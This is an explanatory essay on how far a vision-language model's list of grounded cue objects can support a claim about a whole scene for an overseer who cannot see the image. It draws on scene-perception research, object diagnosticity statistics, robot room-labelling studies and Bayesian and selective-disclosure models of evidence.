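# Can a List of Objects Support a Claim About a Whole Scene?

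## What is a scene-level claim, and why check one from a list of objects?

A scene-level claim is a statement about what kind of place or event a whole image shows, such as "This is a kitchen." By contrast, "There is a kettle on the counter" is about one part of the image, and anyone can check it by looking at that part. AI systems now make both kinds of statement, and one natural way to defend a scene-level claim is to point to objects in the image.

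Suppose a model receives a photograph, outputs "this is an operating room", and draws boxes around a large lamp on a jointed arm, a narrow table and an anaesthesia machine. For a second photograph, it outputs "this is a protest" and draws boxes around some banners and a crowd. The boxed objects are cue objects, meaning objects the model gives as evidence for a scene-level claim.

Such systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Shape and Substance* (2026) describes the usual design in three stages. A vision encoder converts the image into numerical features, a projector converts those features into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them with the user's text to write a response. No stage has to produce a list of objects. The model can answer "operating room" without first naming a lamp, and it may mention the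 lamp only when a user asks for reasons.

A cue object is grounded when the model ties it to a marked place in the image. The mark is usually a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), an outline of the object, or a crop from the image. A checker who has the photograph can look at the marked place to see whether it contains a lamp, for example, or ignore the marks and look at the whole room, but some checkers don't have the photograph.

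### The overseer who cannot see the image

The overseer is the person or model that must accept or reject the claim. Three kinds of overseer have to decide without seeing the scene, each for a different reason.

Some people who rely on image descriptions cannot see the image. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants used it to identify medicines, confirm dosages and judge whether food was done. Some of its errors were hard to notice without sight, such as a dose of 200 mg in place of 100 mg. One participant, who makes clay sculptures, wanted to know how a sighted person would interpret them and asked the application to describe "the parts one by one".

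Other overseers are language models with no visual input. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had two vision-language models that disagreed about an image argue in front of a text-only judge, which read their descriptions and arguments. Some models get much less information. In one set-up in *Latent-Lens* (2026), a small language model has to answer a question from a vision model's reply. In a control condition of *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (2026), a language model decides whether an assistant must see an item to answer a user's question. It gets a phrase such as "a vehicle's license plate", any text on the item and the item's approximate location.

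Privacy rules prevent some reviewers from seeing the picture. At US airports, the TSA screens passengers with body scanners whose monitors show the same generic outline of a person for everyone, with highlights on areas that may need a further check. The officer therefore works only from the marked areas. *Privacy Preserving Semantic Communications in Wireless Edge Networks with Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement between machines, in which each device turns its private photograph into a text description and sends the encrypted text to a server that helps identify sensitive content. The airport officer can screen the passenger again, but someone checking a claim about a photograph often has nothing further to examine.

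Such an overseer would ask for objects partly because other kinds of explanation are of little use to them. Blind users "cannot independently confirm" whether an AI description is accurate, according to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), and they can't see an explanation given as a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image). A long description in words can mix good information with bad. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) give the example of a model that may correctly identify a bar chart but get the highest price on it wrong. Their remedy begins by splitting descriptions into "atomic facts", self-contained units such as "a short-hair cat", and comparing these across the answers of several models.

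A list of cue objects does this splitting in advance. Given only the claim "this is an operating room", the overseer has one thing to accept or reject. The list adds three smaller claims, each tied to a place in the image. The overseer can send the crop of the lamp to a second model and ask what it shows, without passing on the first model's opinion of the room. Debate, a procedure in which models argue before a weaker judge, has early roots in the same situation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces it to experiments in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images.

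When a description is broken into small parts, a reader can also check whether each part fits the scene. Chen and colleagues report that blind users recognise "accordion" as an error when it appears in the description of a kitchen. This check is useful, but it would miss an invented object that is plausible in a kitchen, such as a kettle.

### Scene gist

A sighted person shown the first photograph would not work through a list of objects, because people can grasp the overall meaning of a scene, the kind of place or event it is, in a single glance. Psychologists call this meaning scene gist. Kansas State University's *Recognizing the Gist of a Scene* gives the examples of a beach, a dining room and a street, which a viewer can recognize during the first fixation, the brief pause between two eye movements.

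Much of the early evidence comes from Mary Potter, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starting with an experiment she published with Ellen Levy in 1969. Viewers watched sequences of 16 unrelated pictures, each shown for between 125 milliseconds and two seconds, then tried to pick them out from a mix that included 16 new ones. *Recognition and memory for briefly presented scenes* (Potter, 2012) reports that viewers recognised more than 90% of pictures shown for two seconds but only about half of those shown for 250 milliseconds. People move their eyes three or four times a second, so 250 milliseconds is about the length of an ordinary fixation. Either the viewers had not understood the pictures they failed to recognise, or they had understood them and then forgotten them.

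Potter separated these possibilities by telling viewers beforehand what to look for. In *Meaning in visual search* (1975), some viewers saw the target picture in advance, while others got only a name for it, such as "a boat". Viewers then watched the pictures at up to eight per second. Those who had only the name recognised the target as accurately as those who had seen the picture, and almost as fast. Such a name doesn't specify colours, viewpoint or where things are in the frame, so viewers must have understood what a photograph meant to match it with the name.

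Potter followed this in 1976 with sequences of 16 colour photographs, each shown for 113, 167 or 333 milliseconds. One group took a memory test straight after the sequence, and other groups searched for a target. Viewers were far better at detecting a target than at remembering the pictures, even when they knew the target only by a title, though seeing the picture in advance helped slightly. Potter also showed single photographs for 50 to 120 milliseconds between visual masks, patterns meant to cut short the processing of the picture. Viewers later recognised about half of the photographs shown for 50 milliseconds and 80% of those shown for 120, which was as good as detection had been in the rapid sequences. She concluded that a viewer understands a scene, on average, within about 100 milliseconds, but needs roughly 300 more before the memory can survive another picture.

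In 2014, *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (RSVP stands for rapid serial visual presentation) reported that viewers could still find named targets such as "smiling couple" at better than chance when each picture lasted only 13 milliseconds. Time on screen is a poor guide to processing time, though. Potter notes in her review that a picture shown for 20 milliseconds and followed by a blank screen may be as easy to process as one shown for 100, and that a mask does not necessarily stop all processing of the picture before it. The estimate of about 100 milliseconds is therefore an inference from masking, and the exact number matters less here than the order of magnitude. People get the meaning of a scene in a fraction of a second, well before they could list what is in it.

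These experiments don't show how viewers found the target. "A boat" names both a picture and an object in it, so a viewer might have spotted the boat or taken in the water, masts and horizon all at once.

### Three routes to a scene's identity

Irving Biederman is another of the psychologists whom the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits with first testing scene perception systematically. He set out three ways a viewer might identify a scene, which Greene (2013) summarises in *Statistics of high-level scene context*.

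The viewer might recognise one prominent object that is typical of a single kind of scene. Seeing the anaesthesia machine would be enough to infer the rest of the operating room. Biederman wrote that from an identified object we may quickly know "the kind of company it keeps". Wiesmann and Võ (2023) quote this line in *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, alongside a similar proposal by Alinda Friedman, who held in 1979 that certain objects should be sufficient for recognising a setting without being necessary for it.

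Or the viewer might respond to global features, which belong to the scene as a whole rather than to any object in it. For example, a viewer could tell a wide open view with a distant horizon from a small enclosed room without identifying anything in either. Greene notes that Biederman did not define global features.

The remaining possibility is that the viewer recognises a few related objects and combines them according to their positions, for example a narrow table, a lamp hanging directly over it and a machine at its head. Here the arrangement adds information that the three names do not contain. Henderson (1992) treats the choice between these same alternatives as an open question about vision and finds defenders for each.

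A list of cue objects can fully express only one of these routes, recognition from a single telling object, because that needs just the object's name. It partly captures recognition from related objects, because it names the objects but not how they relate to each other. Bounding boxes restore a little of this information. An overseer can work out from the coordinates that the lamp is above the table in the picture, but not whether it hangs over the table or stands against the wall behind it. The list contains nothing about global features. If a person or a model recognised the operating room from the look of the whole room, a list of lamp, table and machine may be entirely accurate and still omit the basis for the judgement.

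### Four questions about a list of objects

An overseer who receives the claim and the list has four separate things to find out.

1. Are the objects there?
2. Do they favour the claim?
3. Do they exclude the rival scenes?
4. Did the model rely on them?

Presence is the simplest of these and the one that grounding helps with most, because a box either holds an anaesthesia machine or does not. Whether the objects favour the claim depends on how much more often such objects appear in operating rooms than elsewhere, which is a fact about the world outside the photograph. A clock on the wall may be real and correctly boxed but provide almost no evidence that the room is an operating room.

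Rival scenes are the other kinds of scene that the claim must be told apart from. For the operating room, they might include a dental surgery, a veterinary clinic and a training room where students practise on mannequins. A lamp and a table strongly favour "operating room" over "kitchen" but do little to rule out a dental surgery. An anaesthesia machine helps with that, but a veterinary clinic may well own one. Banners and a crowd favour "protest" over "ordinary street", but a parade, an election rally or a football match can have both. Adhikari and Lapata use a version of this distinction, borrowed from the theory of argument, in the instructions for their text-only judge. The judge must assess separately whether an argument's premises are relevant, meaning that each counts for or against the claim, and whether they are sufficient, meaning that together they give enough evidence to decide.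 Most lists that fail in an interesting way are relevant but insufficient.

Reliance is the degree to which the model's claim depended on the objects it lists, and it concerns the model more than the photograph. Even if the objects are all present and are enough to establish the claim, the model may have answered "operating room" because of pale walls and bright light, then picked out the lamp afterwards because lamps make good reasons. This does no harm for this one photograph. But an overseer who accepts the list as an account of how the model judges would wrongly expect it to withhold the claim when the lamp and the machine are missing.

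Two easily confused quantities help with the middle pair of questions. Object frequency is the share of scenes of a given kind that contain the object, written P(object | scene). Diagnosticity is the share of images containing the object that show the given kind of scene, written P(scene | object). Greene illustrates the difference with chairs and toilets. Chairs are frequent in dining rooms but not diagnostic of them, because bedrooms, offices and conference rooms also have chairs. Toilets are diagnostic of bathrooms because they are found almost nowhere else.

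In an invented set of 300 photographs, 100 show dining rooms, 100 show offices and 100 show bathrooms. Chairs appear in 95 of the dining rooms, 90 of the offices and 5 of the bathrooms. The chair's frequency in dining rooms is 95%, but its diagnosticity for dining rooms is 50%, because only half of the 190 photographs with a chair show a dining room. Toilets appear in 60 of the bathrooms (the camera points away from the toilet in the other 40) and in no other room, so their frequency in bathrooms is 60% and their diagnosticity is 100%. An overseer who is told that a photograph contains a toilet can be confident it shows a bathroom, but would learn rather little from being told that there is no toilet.

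Wiesmann and Võ call P(scene | object) "specificity" rather than diagnosticity, but Greene uses "specificity" for the number of kinds of scene in which an object occurs. The value of P(scene | object) depends on the collection of images used to calculate it. Removing the 100 offices from the invented set raises the chair's diagnosticity for dining rooms from 50% to 95%, even though the dining rooms are unchanged. A diagnosticity figure is therefore useful to an overseer only if the collection includes the rival scenes that matter for the claim being checked.

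## How much do a scene's objects reveal about its category?

Measuring diagnosticity requires a large set of photographs in which someone has named everything. Greene built one because experimenters had relied on intuition about which objects belong in which scenes. In one experiment, they chose a sandcastle as the object that fits a beach, though most beaches have none.

The collection holds 3,499 colour photographs of 16 kinds of scene. Eight are indoor (bathroom, bedroom, conference room, corridor, dining room, kitchen, living room and office), four are urban (skyscrapers, streets, city centres and highways) and four are natural (coast, open country, mountain and forest). Over several months, Greene and three other people outlined and labelled every region they could name. Greene then corrected misspellings and merged synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa", which left 48,167 outlined objects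 with 617 different names. The median photograph had 11 objects. Kitchens averaged 33 and mountain scenes five.

### The complete list

Greene reduced each photograph to a bag of objects, which records a scene's objects but not their arrangement. Each bag was a row of 617 numbers, mostly zeros, giving the count of each named object in the photograph. A linear classifier, which learns how strongly each object counts for one category over another and adds up the results, trained on 3,498 of these rows and then guessed the category of the one left out. Over all the photographs, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. It did best on bathrooms (99%) and worst on forests (82%).

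Adding the objects' rough positions did not help classify the scenes. When Greene divided each photograph into quadrants and counted the objects in each quadrant separately, accuracy slipped to 89.6%, probably because the classifier had four times as many numbers to learn from and no more photographs. Most objects appeared in only one or two of the 16 categories, so their names were already enough to identify the category, and the others tended to be in the same part of the picture whatever the scene. But quadrants are a crude measure of arrangement, because counting the objects in each one doesn't show whether one object is on top of another. Greene points out that a dining room and a conference room may both contain a table, chairs and a telephone, and that a telephone on top of the table suggests a conference room.

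The 92% also depends on a broad definition of "object", which included anything visible with a name, such as "sky", "wall", "fog" and "mountain". Someone who knows that a photograph contains sky and a mountain knows something about its layout, and may more or less know its category too. The label "mountain" appears in every mountain scene and "tree" in 96% of the forests, while the three most common "objects" in corridors are wall, floor and ceiling. Greene acknowledges the problem and notes that the regions forming a scene's boundaries are the most useful for telling categories apart, but finds no clear line between them and ordinary objects. The 92% is therefore the accuracy of an inventory of everything nameable, which contains much more than a list of boxed items such as lamps and banners.

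The photographs were also tidier than most. Many of the indoor ones came from estate agents' websites, and many of the outdoor ones came from a stock photo library. Greene repeated the analyses on 1,220 pictures that users of the labelling tool had uploaded. These were more ordinary, and the classifiers did worse on them in every case.

People probably don't recognise scenes by listing their objects. In the strictest test that Greene cites, viewers could accurately report only one object from a scene shown for 250 milliseconds. The classifier matched the overall performance of people in an experiment with brief glimpses, but it made different mistakes. When errors were averaged by group (indoor, urban and natural), the classifier's errors correlated negatively with people's (−0.88), though three groups give too few numbers for the exact value to mean much.

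### What a missing object reveals

Diagnosticity is a poor guide to which objects matter most because it is inflated for rare ones. Nearly a quarter of the 617 object names occur only once in the collection, and each of these automatically has a diagnosticity of 100% for the category where it appears. More common objects can also have misleading scores when the collection lacks other kinds of scenes that contain them. For example, microphones score 100% for conference rooms in a collection without concert halls, churches or radio studios.

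Greene therefore also calculated mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. If S is whether a photograph shows a given kind of scene and O is whether it contains a given object, then

I(S, O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the scene before anyone checks for the object. H(S | O) is the average uncertainty left after checking, across photographs with and without the object.

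The invented set of 300 photographs from the previous section shows why the second group matters. A third of the photographs show bathrooms, so the uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a bathroom starts at 0.92 bits. Toilets appear in 60 of the bathrooms and in no other room, so finding one removes all the uncertainty. But 240 photographs have no toilet, and 40 of those show bathrooms. After checking for a toilet, the average uncertainty across all 300 photographs is 0.52 bits, so the toilet's mutual information with "bathroom" is 0.40 bits.

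Chairs appear in 5 of the bathrooms and 185 of the other rooms. A photograph with a chair is almost certainly not a bathroom (5 in 190 are), and a photograph without one probably is (95 in 110 are). Knowing whether a chair is present leaves an average uncertainty of 0.32 bits, so the chair's mutual information is 0.60 bits. Checking for a chair is a better test for a bathroom than checking for a toilet, even though the chair's diagnosticity for bathrooms is below 3%.

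Greene's real photographs show the same effect. "Sky" is among the ten most informative objects for bathrooms and bedrooms, and "chair" is among the ten for coasts and forests, because their absence is evidence for those categories. *Active Semantic Perception*, a 2025 paper on how robots explore buildings, uses a related idea. It adds "nothing" nodes to the robot's map to mark empty space, on the grounds that "The absence of objects is informative".

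A list of cue objects doesn't show which objects are absent, though absence can also be evidence of the scene's category. Greene's classifier received zeros for absent objects as well as counts for present ones, so it could use the lack of a sky or a chair. An overseer who reads "lamp, table, anaesthesia machine" can't tell whether the room had no dentist's chair or the model left it off the list. The overseer would have to ask about the chair before using its absence as evidence.

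### Short lists

Greene ranked the 617 object names by mutual information and found that the classifier needed only the best 64 to reach the ceiling. With far fewer objects, accuracy depended heavily on which ones were chosen. Six picked at random gave 15.1% accuracy, while the six most informative gave 51.4%.

Those six were sky, building, chair, road, table and ceiling, and at least three of them describe the setting more than anything in it. They were the same six for every photograph. A model that lists cue objects can choose different ones for each image, such as the stove in a kitchen or the toilet in a bathroom, so 51.4% is not an upper limit on what six well-chosen objects can convey about one image.

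Greene also tried six statistics that leave out the objects' names: the number of objects, the number of different kinds, their average size, how much their sizes varied, the average position of their mass and how regularly they were spaced. With these, the classifier was 61% accurate, slightly better than with the six best names, though the difference was only borderline significant. This suggests that, for the same number of features, the amount and spread of objects reveal about as much about a scene's category as their names do. But when Greene trained the classifier on the main collection and tested it on the second one, accuracy fell to 17%. That is still above chance, but much of the 61% must have come from how the photographs in the main collection were taken and labelled.

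A natural way to make a short list of objects for an image is to name whatever stands out. Greene checked how much prominent objects reveal about a scene's category. The largest object in a photograph had an average diagnosticity of 0.32 for its scene, and the object nearest the centre did about as well, at 0.33. Individual values ranged from below 0.05 to almost 1, so a prominent object is sometimes enough to identify the category and sometimes reveals almost nothing about it.

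Several objects together indicate a scene's category better than one does. The most frequent object in a category had an average diagnosticity of 0.35, compared with 0.78 for the most frequent group of five. For kitchens, this group was cabinet, counter, tap, sink and window. Even when all five objects in a group are present, about one image in five would, on average, show a different kind of scene.

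Listing more objects does little to identify a scene's category when scenes in another category contain them too. Conference rooms and dining rooms share eight of their ten most common pairs of objects, including table with chair and ceiling with chair. The most common group of five objects in conference rooms is ceiling, chair, light, table and window, and a dining room could easily contain all of them. The most informative object is often absent. A projection screen would distinguish the two categories, since none of the other 15 categories had one, but only 19% of the conference rooms did.

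### One object, shown to people

Wiesmann and Võ tested whether people can identify a scene's category from one object. They took 240 black-and-white photographs from 16 categories, cut a single object out of each and placed it on a plain grey background at its original size and position. The categories overlapped with Greene's but included others, such as classroom, restaurant, beach and playground. In the first experiment, 64 people saw each object for one second, chose between indoor and outdoor, and then picked one of eight categories of that type.

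Wiesmann and Võ's viewers correctly judged whether a scene was indoors or outdoors 96.6% of the time and chose the correct one of the 16 categories 73.3% of the time. The 73.3% shows how much a well-chosen object can reveal about a scene's category, and it measures something different from the 0.32 that Greene found for the largest object. Greene used whatever was largest, which could be a wall or the sky. Wiesmann and Võ selected objects that were easy to recognise and typical of their kind, and their viewers could see what each one looked like.

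Three further experiments, each with new participants, changed how the objects appeared.

| Experiment | What people saw | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut-out object for one second | 73.3% |
| 2 | The same cut-outs for 50 milliseconds | 52.6% |
| 3 | Cut-outs resized and centred, for 50 milliseconds | 62.1% |
| 4 | A typical picture of the same kind of object, for 50 milliseconds | 55.2% |

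Resizing raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for indoor scenes and by about five for outdoor scenes. Many of the useful indoor objects were small and had been hard to make out at a glance. An overseer who receives an object's name or an enlarged crop does not have this problem.

The fourth experiment comes closest to reading an object's name in a list. For example, the researchers replaced the actual chair from a restaurant with a typical restaurant chair found on the web. Accuracy fell by about seven points, so an object's particular look seems to carry some information about its scene, but most of the benefit remained. This result still overstates what a name alone conveys, because a picture of a restaurant chair could differ from a picture of a classroom chair, though both are called "chair". A crop therefore gives the overseer some information that the name omits.

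Wiesmann and Võ also examined what makes an object useful. From the second experiment on, participants rated each object on questions such as whether it occurs only in the given scene, whether such scenes usually contain it, how big it is and whether it suggests what people do there. Frequency and specificity (Wiesmann and Võ's term for diagnosticity) predicted success best. A stove, for example, scores high on both for kitchens. How often people use an object helped a little in the third and fourth experiments. Whether an object suggested the scene's layout made little difference, though layout could hardly matter when participants saw a single object on a grey background.

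People's ratings of frequency and specificity predicted the results better than counts from labelled photographs did, including those from a database of more than 22,000 images. Counts restricted to the task's 16 categories generally predicted the results better than counts over the full database, which covered more than 800 categories. This is probably because participants compared each object only with the scenes on offer. Wiesmann and Võ give the example of a visitor to someone's flat who sees a laid table with chairs and concludes that this is the dining room, without considering a restaurant. The visitor can sensibly ignore restaurants, but an overseer who doesn't know where a photograph comes from has no given set of options, and might become overconfident by making one up.

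In every experiment, some objects were not enough to identify their scene. A desert may contain hardly any objects, and a tap could belong to a kitchen or a bathroom. The same ambiguity arises with words alone. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives a text-only language model just an object's name and uses a relaxed scoring rule, because one name can fit several scenes.

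### Language models that name rooms from lists

Roboticists have tested a task close to the overseer's. A household robot asked to fetch a spoon has to know which room is the kitchen. Many robots store a 3D scene graph, a map with nodes for floors, rooms and objects, and the room nodes need labels. *Extracting Zero-shot Common Sense from Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a method in which a language model that receives only text infers each label from the objects in the room, without any training for the task. These studies cover rooms, mostly in homes, not events such as protests.

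A larger test came from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Large (Visual) Language Models for Robot 3D Scene Understanding*. They used about 1,870 rooms of 23 types from a collection of scanned buildings, with the collection's own object labels, so errors in detecting objects played no part. Listing everything would have buried the useful objects among lights and chairs, so they chose three objects per room, taking those with the lowest entropy:

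H(o) = −Σ p(r | o) log p(r | o)

The sum runs over the room types r, and p(r | o) is the diagnosticity of object o for room type r. A bed has low entropy because nearly all beds are in bedrooms, while a chair has high entropy because chairs are spread over many kinds of room. For each room, the language model GPT-J then scored 23 sentences stating that a room containing these three objects is called a bedroom, a kitchen and so on. The answer was the room type in the sentence it rated most probable.

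Accuracy depended on how the three objects were chosen. GPT-J named about half of the rooms correctly when the probabilities used to choose them came from real counts, but little more than a quarter when they came from its own estimates. The rooms and the model were the same in both cases, and every listed object was in the room.

In the best condition, accuracy for bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms ranged from 79% to 97%. Lobbies and family rooms were much harder to identify, because they tend to contain only things like tables and chairs. The wording of the labels also affected accuracy. One set of labels had 201 names and the other had 35. The shorter set used "appliance" for both stoves and washing machines, which made kitchens hard to tell from laundry rooms. It also shortened "ping-pong table" to "table" and "garage door" to "door". An overseer could lose evidence in the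 same way if a model wrote "table" where it could have written "operating table".

Chen and colleagues got higher scores by fine-tuning a different language model on descriptions that gave the room's dimensions and every object's name, number and position. That model reached 69.1%. Leaving out the positions lowered the score by less than two points with the detailed names but by more than four with the coarse ones. This fits Greene's result for quadrants, in that position adds little unless the names are vague.

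Object lists even outperformed images in this study. A vision-language model fine-tuned on views from random points in the rooms identified 53.2% of rooms from the images alone and 68.6% when it also received the object names. Some views showed little more than a wall, while the list covered the whole room. An overseer usually has the reverse problem, because the list covers only part of one image.

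The object names in all of these tests were correct. Werby, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs for Language-Grounded Robot Navigation*, measured the effect of using machine-generated names. Their system, HOV-SG, maps a building from video with depth measurements and labels the objects it finds. For eight scanned homes, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the list of objects in each room and asked them to choose the room's type from a fixed set. They compared the answers with those from HOV-SG's own method, which matches ten representative views of each room to the possible room types without using an object list.

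| Basis for naming the room | Exact match | Correct in a human check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, true object names | 66.89% | 81.49% |
| GPT-4, true object names | 79.86% | 84.25% |
| GPT-3.5, detected object names | 28.48% | 42.95% |
| GPT-4, detected object names | 59.47% | 62.55% |
| HOV-SG, views of the room | 73.93% | 84.10% |

In the human check, answers with the right meaning but different wording also counted as correct. By that measure, GPT-4 did as well as the method that used images when it had a true list, but fell more than 20 points behind with a machine-made list. Detection was hard for HOV-SG. In a separate test with 1,624 possible names, its five best guesses included the right name for only 18% of objects. Most of the lost accuracy here came from errors about whether the objects are there, which is one of the overseer's four questions.

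The newest result on this benchmark comes from Maggio, Gorlo and colleagues (2026). *FOUND-IT* describes their system, which also names rooms from images and reached 78.05%. They compare this with GPT-4's 59.47%, but that figure is from 2024 and depended on an older object detector and an older language model. Given the true object names, GPT-4 scored 79.86%, still slightly higher than the new system. A current detector and language model would probably close much of the gap. The approach is still in use. *A Topological Representation with Object-Path Graphs for Open-Vocabulary Instance Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that labels each room by sending a language model the objects it has detected there.

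## When do listed objects add up to adequate support?

The language models in these tests answered with the name of a room. An overseer also needs to know how much confidence a list of objects justifies, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to work that out. For a scene s and cue objects c₁ to cₙ,

P(s | c₁, …, cₙ) = P(s) P(c₁, …, cₙ | s) / Σ P(r) P(c₁, …, cₙ | r)

The sum runs over every scene r that the photograph might show, including s. P(s) is the prior, the probability of scene s before anyone considers the objects. P(c₁, …, cₙ | s) is the likelihood, the share of photographs of scene s that contain all the listed objects. With a single object, the likelihood is the object frequency and the formula gives the diagnosticity.

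### Four cues for an operating room

Suppose a model labels a photograph "operating room" and lists a surgical lamp, an operating table, an anaesthesia machine and sterile drapes. The rival scenes are a veterinary theatre, a simulation suite where trainees practise on mannequins, and a procedure room for minor treatments. All the numbers below are assumed rather than measured.

| | Operating room | Veterinary theatre | Simulation suite | Procedure room |
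|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Lamp | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Table | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Anaesthesia machine | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Drapes | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Human arm with a drip | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If the cues are independent within each kind of scene, meaning that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another, the likelihood of the whole list is the product of the cues' likelihoods. For the operating room, the prior times the likelihoods of the four cues is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.390. The same calculation gives 0.045 for the veterinary theatre, 0.039 for the simulation suite and 0.0009 for the procedure room. The four products add up to 0.475, so the probability that the scene is an operating room is 0.390 / 0.475, or 0.82.

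Almost all of the increase from 0.60 came from the procedure room, which fell from 0.20 to 0.002. The veterinary theatre fell only from 0.10 to 0.095, and the simulation suite from 0.10 to 0.08. The reason is easier to see when the rule compares two possibilities at a time, as in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a paper on the economics of information. The odds between two scenes after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is in one scene as in the other. The four cues are 144 times as probable in an operating room as in a procedure room, but only 1.4 times as probable as in a veterinary theatre.

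If the model also lists a human arm with a drip, the probability of an operating room rises to 0.98. The arm is 50 times as probable in an operating room as in a veterinary theatre, and it would take more than 70 independent cues as weak as the lamp to shift those odds as far. But the arm is equally probable in an operating room and a procedure room, so for that comparison it is what Milgrom calls neutral news. The list works because the machine and the table had already made a procedure room unlikely. However long a list is, it needs to include, for each rival scene, something that the rival would be unlikely to contain.

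The probability of "operating room" also depends on where the photograph came from. If it came from a veterinary college, and the priors for the operating room and the veterinary theatre were swapped, the same four cues would leave "operating room" at 0.17. Adding the arm would raise it to 0.82. Forgetting a rival scene inflates the probability, just as removing the offices inflated the chair's diagnosticity for dining rooms. An overseer who considered the procedure room as the only rival would put the operating room at 0.998 on the original four cues.

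The required probability depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) gives the usual rule for an evaluator who must accept or reject a claim, which is to accept if the likelihood ratio is above a threshold. The threshold rises with the prior odds against the claim and with the harm of a wrong acceptance relative to a wrong rejection. If a wrong acceptance is nine times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the overseer should accept only at a probability of 0.90 or more. The five cues would then be adequate support, but the four would not.

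### Cues that come as a set

Hospitals don't furnish rooms by tossing a coin for each object. A room with a surgical lamp probably has an operating table under it, whatever kind of room it is, so the table tells the overseer less than its own likelihoods suggest. The correct likelihood for two cues is

P(c₁, c₂ | s) = P(c₁ | s) P(c₂ | c₁, s)

where the last term is the probability of finding the second cue in a photograph of scene s that already contains the first.

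In the extreme case, the table, the machine and the drapes always accompany the lamp in all four kinds of room. The last term is then 1 for each of them, and the whole list provides only as much evidence as the lamp alone. The probability of an operating room is 0.57 / 0.85, or 0.67, whereas multiplying the separate likelihoods gave 0.82. The probability of a procedure room, which the four cues seemed to have eliminated, returns to 0.12. Adding the arm raises the probability of an operating room only to 0.83, because the arm doesn't help distinguish it from a procedure room.

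Real cues fall between these extremes, and an overseer who sees only names cannot tell where. One safeguard is to measure groups of objects directly. Greene's figure of 0.78 for the most frequent group of five already accounts for dependence, because it comes from counting the photographs that contain all five. Dependence can also make a list stronger, when a rival scene often contains each of two objects but seldom both. For lists of standard equipment, though, the usual error is to count one fact several times. A cue that the model guessed from the scene adds no support.

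### Cues chosen from many candidates

The calculations so far assume that the overseer wrote the list in advance and the model only reported which items were there. But usually the model processes the photograph first and then chooses what to list.

Suppose 20 objects count as cues for an operating room, and each appears in photographs of a different scene with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If the overseer names four of them in advance, a photograph of the different scene contains all four with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. But if the model can choose any four of the 20, the probability that the photograph contains enough of them is about 0.89, because it contains six on average and only four are needed.

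Suppose also that each cue appears in the right scene with probability 0.8. A photograph of the right scene then contains all four named cues with probability 0.41, which is 51 times the probability for the wrong scene. Almost every photograph of the right scene has at least four cues to list, but so do 89% of photographs of the wrong scene, so the ratio for listing any four is only 1.1. The same four true statements about the same photograph can therefore multiply the odds by 51 or by 1.1, depending on who chose them. This can happen without dishonesty, because a model that has settled on "operating room" will tend to list supporting objects when asked for them.

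Selection weakens the evidence much less when each cue is rare in the wrong scene. If each cue had a probability of 0.01 there instead of 0.3, the chance of finding at least four of the 20 would be about 0.00004. Weak cues that the model is free to choose add almost no support, but it will seldom find a human patient in a veterinary theatre, even after a long search.

Di Tillio and colleagues study a general version of this problem, in which an evaluator sees the highest few observations from a larger set, as when an exam candidate chooses which questions to answer. They find that selection can leave the evaluator better or worse informed than the same number of random observations would, depending on how the noise in the observations is distributed. Normally distributed noise has a thin upper tail, so the highest of many observations are closely bunched and reveal the underlying quality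 more precisely than random ones would. Exponential noise has a fatter upper tail, so the highest observations are more scattered and selection leaves the evaluator worse informed.

In this analysis, the evaluator knows how many observations the selector had to choose from, but an overseer of a vision-language model usually doesn't. Selected observations are also correlated with each other given the true state, so it is wrong to multiply their likelihoods as if they were independent, even if the objects are independent in the world.

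### What to infer from silence

Economists have studied how someone should read a selective report. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport them. His position resembles that of an AI model that lists only objects that are in the photograph, though we don't have to assume that the AI model has a similar incentive.

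The salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. He can always disclose all the data, so he would never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full data would. A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports also can't be too optimistic on average. Since the estimate is never too low, it must match the full data every time. This works because the buyer practises what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as the report allows, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it.

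In another version of the model, which is closer to a short list, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of observations, fewer than the salesman has. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing), the salesman reports the most favourable observations and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the weakest one reported.

An overseer who asks for the four strongest cues can also reason this way. A human arm is much stronger evidence against a veterinary theatre than the lamp or the table, so a model choosing its strongest cues would have listed an arm if it had seen one. In the stipulated example, half of the operating-room photographs show no arm, as do 99% of the veterinary-theatre photographs. If the list omits an arm because none is visible, the probability of an operating room falls from 0.82 to 0.71.

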